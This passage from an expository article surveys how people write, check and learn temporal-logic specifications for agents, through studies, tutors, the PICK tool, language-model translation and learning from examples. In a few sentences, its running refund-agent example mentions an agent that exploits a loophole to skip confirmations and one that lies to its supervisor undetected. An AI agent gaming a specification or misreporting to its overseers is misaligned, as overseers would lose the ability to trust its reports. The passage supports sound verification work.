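This looks right, because it requires a refund at some point and none afterwards. But it puts no condition on the steps *before* that point. The trace {refund}, {refund}, {confirm} satisfies it, because the second refund has no refund after it. So would a trace with fifty refunds, as long as the run continued for a step after the last one. On finite traces the formula also wrongly rejects {approve}, {refund}, because X is false at the last step. A correct version is

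¬refund U (refund ∧ ¬X F refund)

Fourteen people left out the condition on earlier steps. Four of them were in the symposium group, where each respondent saw only two of the five writing prompts.

The other error concerns the length of the trace. One respondent, asked to describe G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), correctly explained that a red light is followed by a state without one and then a state with one, but added that the trace must have at least three states. No finite trace with a red light satisfies this formula, because every red light requires another one two steps later. Seven responses contained this kind of error. If *red* meant "the agent sends its supervisor a report", the agent could satisfy the formula only by never sending one.

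In the 2022 study, the most common mistake people made when writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Without G, the "always" operator, the confirmation rule becomes refund → F confirm, which applies only to step 0, so an agent that waits one step before its first refund never has to confirm anything.

The symposium's 34% comes from only 24 respondents, and only eleven of them claimed to know LTLf in particular. They had 15 minutes in the session, but more than half finished later, and six of those may have been colleagues who never attended. People chose whether to answer, so the sample may not be typical. The figure also appears to pool the LTL and LTLf versions of each answer, so one misunderstanding can count twice.

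On the other hand, these were tiny formulas about lights. Suppose someone writes a specification of five such formulas and has a 21% chance of getting each one wrong, the lowest error rate for writing in any of the five surveys. If the errors are independent, all five formulas will be right only 31% of the time.

### Training

The most obvious remedy is to teach people the logic. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor based on the errors catalogued in these studies. The tutor changes a correct formula in ways that match known misconceptions, for example by deleting a G, and uses the results as wrong answers in a multiple-choice question. Someone who picks a wrong answer sees a trace that satisfies only one of the two formulas, the one they picked or the correct one. After five or more mistakes,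 the tutor explains the misconception that best fits them and gives more questions about it.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. A missing or imagined "always" was again the most common mistake, appearing in 29% of wrong answers. These figures show which mistakes people make, but not whether practice corrects them.

Training may not help much. The LTLf students had attended lectures on both logics and done homework on LTL, on which one class got 92% of the answers right. They still wrote more than a fifth of their formulas wrong. *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether active learning, a standard teaching method, would help people with the capture-the-flag task, and found that validation was still difficult.

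### Judging runs instead of formulas

People are much better at judging a single trace than at writing a formula, and several tools use this. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents one called PICK. The user describes a requirement in English, and a language model proposes several formulas. PICK then finds traces that some of the formulas accept and others reject, and asks the user which traces are acceptable. It discards a formula after two mismatches with the user's answers, and continues until at most one formula is left.

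For the rule about exactly one refund, PICK might show the manager the trace {refund}, {refund}, {confirm}. The manager only has to know that two refunds break the rule. Rejecting the trace counts against the faulty formula but not the correct one, and the manager never has to read either formula.

The researchers tested PICK on 50 crowdworkers who weren't expected to know any LTL. The three prompts were about a red light, and the candidates were formulas that LTL-trained people had written in the two earlier studies, including incorrect ones. The crowdworkers ended with the correct formula 56% of the time, while the trained people had written a correct one 43% to 44% of the time. *Eventually, Understanding*, a 2026 talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, reports that the median user classified between 8 and 13 traces per prompt.

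This is a good result for people who don't know the logic, but the clear improvement came from only one of the three prompts, the one about "exactly once". The comparison also favours the crowdworkers, since the correct formula was always among their candidates, whereas the trained people had to write it themselves. Even so, the crowdworkers didn't end up with the correct formula 44% of the time.

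A language model may also offer no correct candidate. Prasad and colleagues tested this case with regular expressions for dates. Among people who only read the list of candidates, 26% realised that none was right, while 66% to 70% of those who classified examples correctly eliminated every candidate. Part of this gain may be accidental, because people who classify carelessly also tend to eliminate everything.

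### Letting a language model translate

Language models can translate English into temporal formulas, and most users will probably prefer this to learning the logic. The models' accuracy depends heavily on what counts as correct.

In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) tested translation on 218 real requirements for medical ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems. Their tool, ARTEMIS, has the model translate each requirement into a restricted form of English that software can convert into logic. In this form, "upon" means the first time a condition becomes true and "whenever" means every time. The model made ten attempts per requirement, and the translation counted as a success if at least one was logically equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible.

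ARTEMIS succeeded about 1.4 to 1.6 times as often as the best competing method. On 101 requirements whose structure an earlier tool couldn't handle, it succeeded 61% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 27% of the time with GPT-4.1. It never produced a plausible formula for 14% of all the requirements, even with up to 1,000 attempts by Gemini. Both models are from 2025, and today's models probably do better.

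These figures measure agreement with a reference formula, or in this case with any of several. For one ventilator requirement, the experts accepted 64 different formulas as plausible, so a translation that matches any of them counts as correct, although the engineer who wrote the requirement may have meant only one. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it couldn't tell from an ambiguous sentence which reading the engineer intended. Someone also has to find the right formula among the ten attempts.

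ARTEMIS helps with this by showing the user traces, choosing each one so that the answer eliminates about half of the remaining candidates where possible. It never needed more than 11 traces, while an earlier tool needed up to 93. But the "user" in this test was a program that answered from an expert's formula and never made a mistake.

Other methods, such as *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), offer statistical guarantees. Conformal methods calibrate a model on examples with known answers, so their guarantees apply to instructions that resemble those examples. The guarantees also depend on how the people who supplied the answers interpreted the instructions.

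Another safeguard is to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to approve it. This may not help much, because people in the capture-the-flag experiment judged specifications no more accurately in English than in symbols. English can also hide differences between formulas. The LTL tutor's template for G(refund → F confirm) gives roughly "whenever there is a refund, eventually there will be a confirmation", which a reader could easily take to mean the stricter rule G(refund → X F confirm).

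If one model translates English into formulas and back, it can make the same mistake twice. Many people wrongly believe that p U q can be true when q never happens. A model that makes this error would translate "no refund until approval" as ¬refund U approve, then translate the formula back as "no refund until approval". The shop would approve the sentence without learning that the formula also requires an approval to arrive. Showing the shop a run in which nothing happens would reveal the problem, because the shop would accept the run even though it violates the formula.

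A robot's user also has to check which objects and places the instructions refer to. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, which translates instructions into LTL and identifies those objects and places. A plan that satisfies the formula may still send the robot to the wrong table, so the user needs to inspect both the translation and the map of what each phrase refers to.

### Learning the formula from examples

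A developer can also infer a formula from examples of good behaviour, and possibly bad behaviour, instead of starting from a sentence. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists this as one of the two main ways to obtain a specification. The other is to state the specification directly or translate it.

Many formulas fit any set of examples. Suppose the shop supplies 500 recordings of its best employee, who always issues the refund in the step right after the approval. The recordings fit the rule that a refund must come after an approval, but they also fit the rule that it must come *immediately* after. If the employee never worked at night, the recordings also fit a ban on refunds at night. If all the examples are good ones, a formula that is always true fits them too.

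More examples can't remove all the ambiguity. If the longest recording has N steps, F approve and "an approval comes within the first N steps" are true of exactly the same recordings. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* separates the two with a longer trace in which the approval comes just after the deadline, but a formula with a later deadline would fit that trace too. A learner therefore has to prefer some formulas, usually shorter ones, and the shop may have meant a different one.

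*Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) adds a written explanation to the examples. A language model proposes a formula, and a search program improves it. The researchers judged that the result expressed the intent of the original formula in 16 of 17 test cases. But they had generated the examples from that formula and written the explanation to match it, so the test measures how well the method recovers a known formula, which is easier than finding out what a user wants.

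In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the learner chooses its own examples. It keeps every LTLf formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far, as many as 5.1 million, and requests a label for a trace on which two of them disagree. It is certain to find the right formula or an equivalent one if the right formula is within the size limit, every label is correct, and the learner compares all the remaining candidates. In the experiments, it found all 36 targets and needed, on average, between two and seven labels beyond the initial ten.

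The teacher in these experiments was again a program. A person who mislabels 5% of traces has a 44% chance of labeling all 16 correctly, and in this method a single wrong label permanently eliminates the correct formula. PICK waits for two disagreements partly for this reason.

The learner can also use only the propositions somebody gave it. If none of them records what the refund agent tells its supervisor, the shop can't give different labels to two runs that differ only in whether the agent lied.
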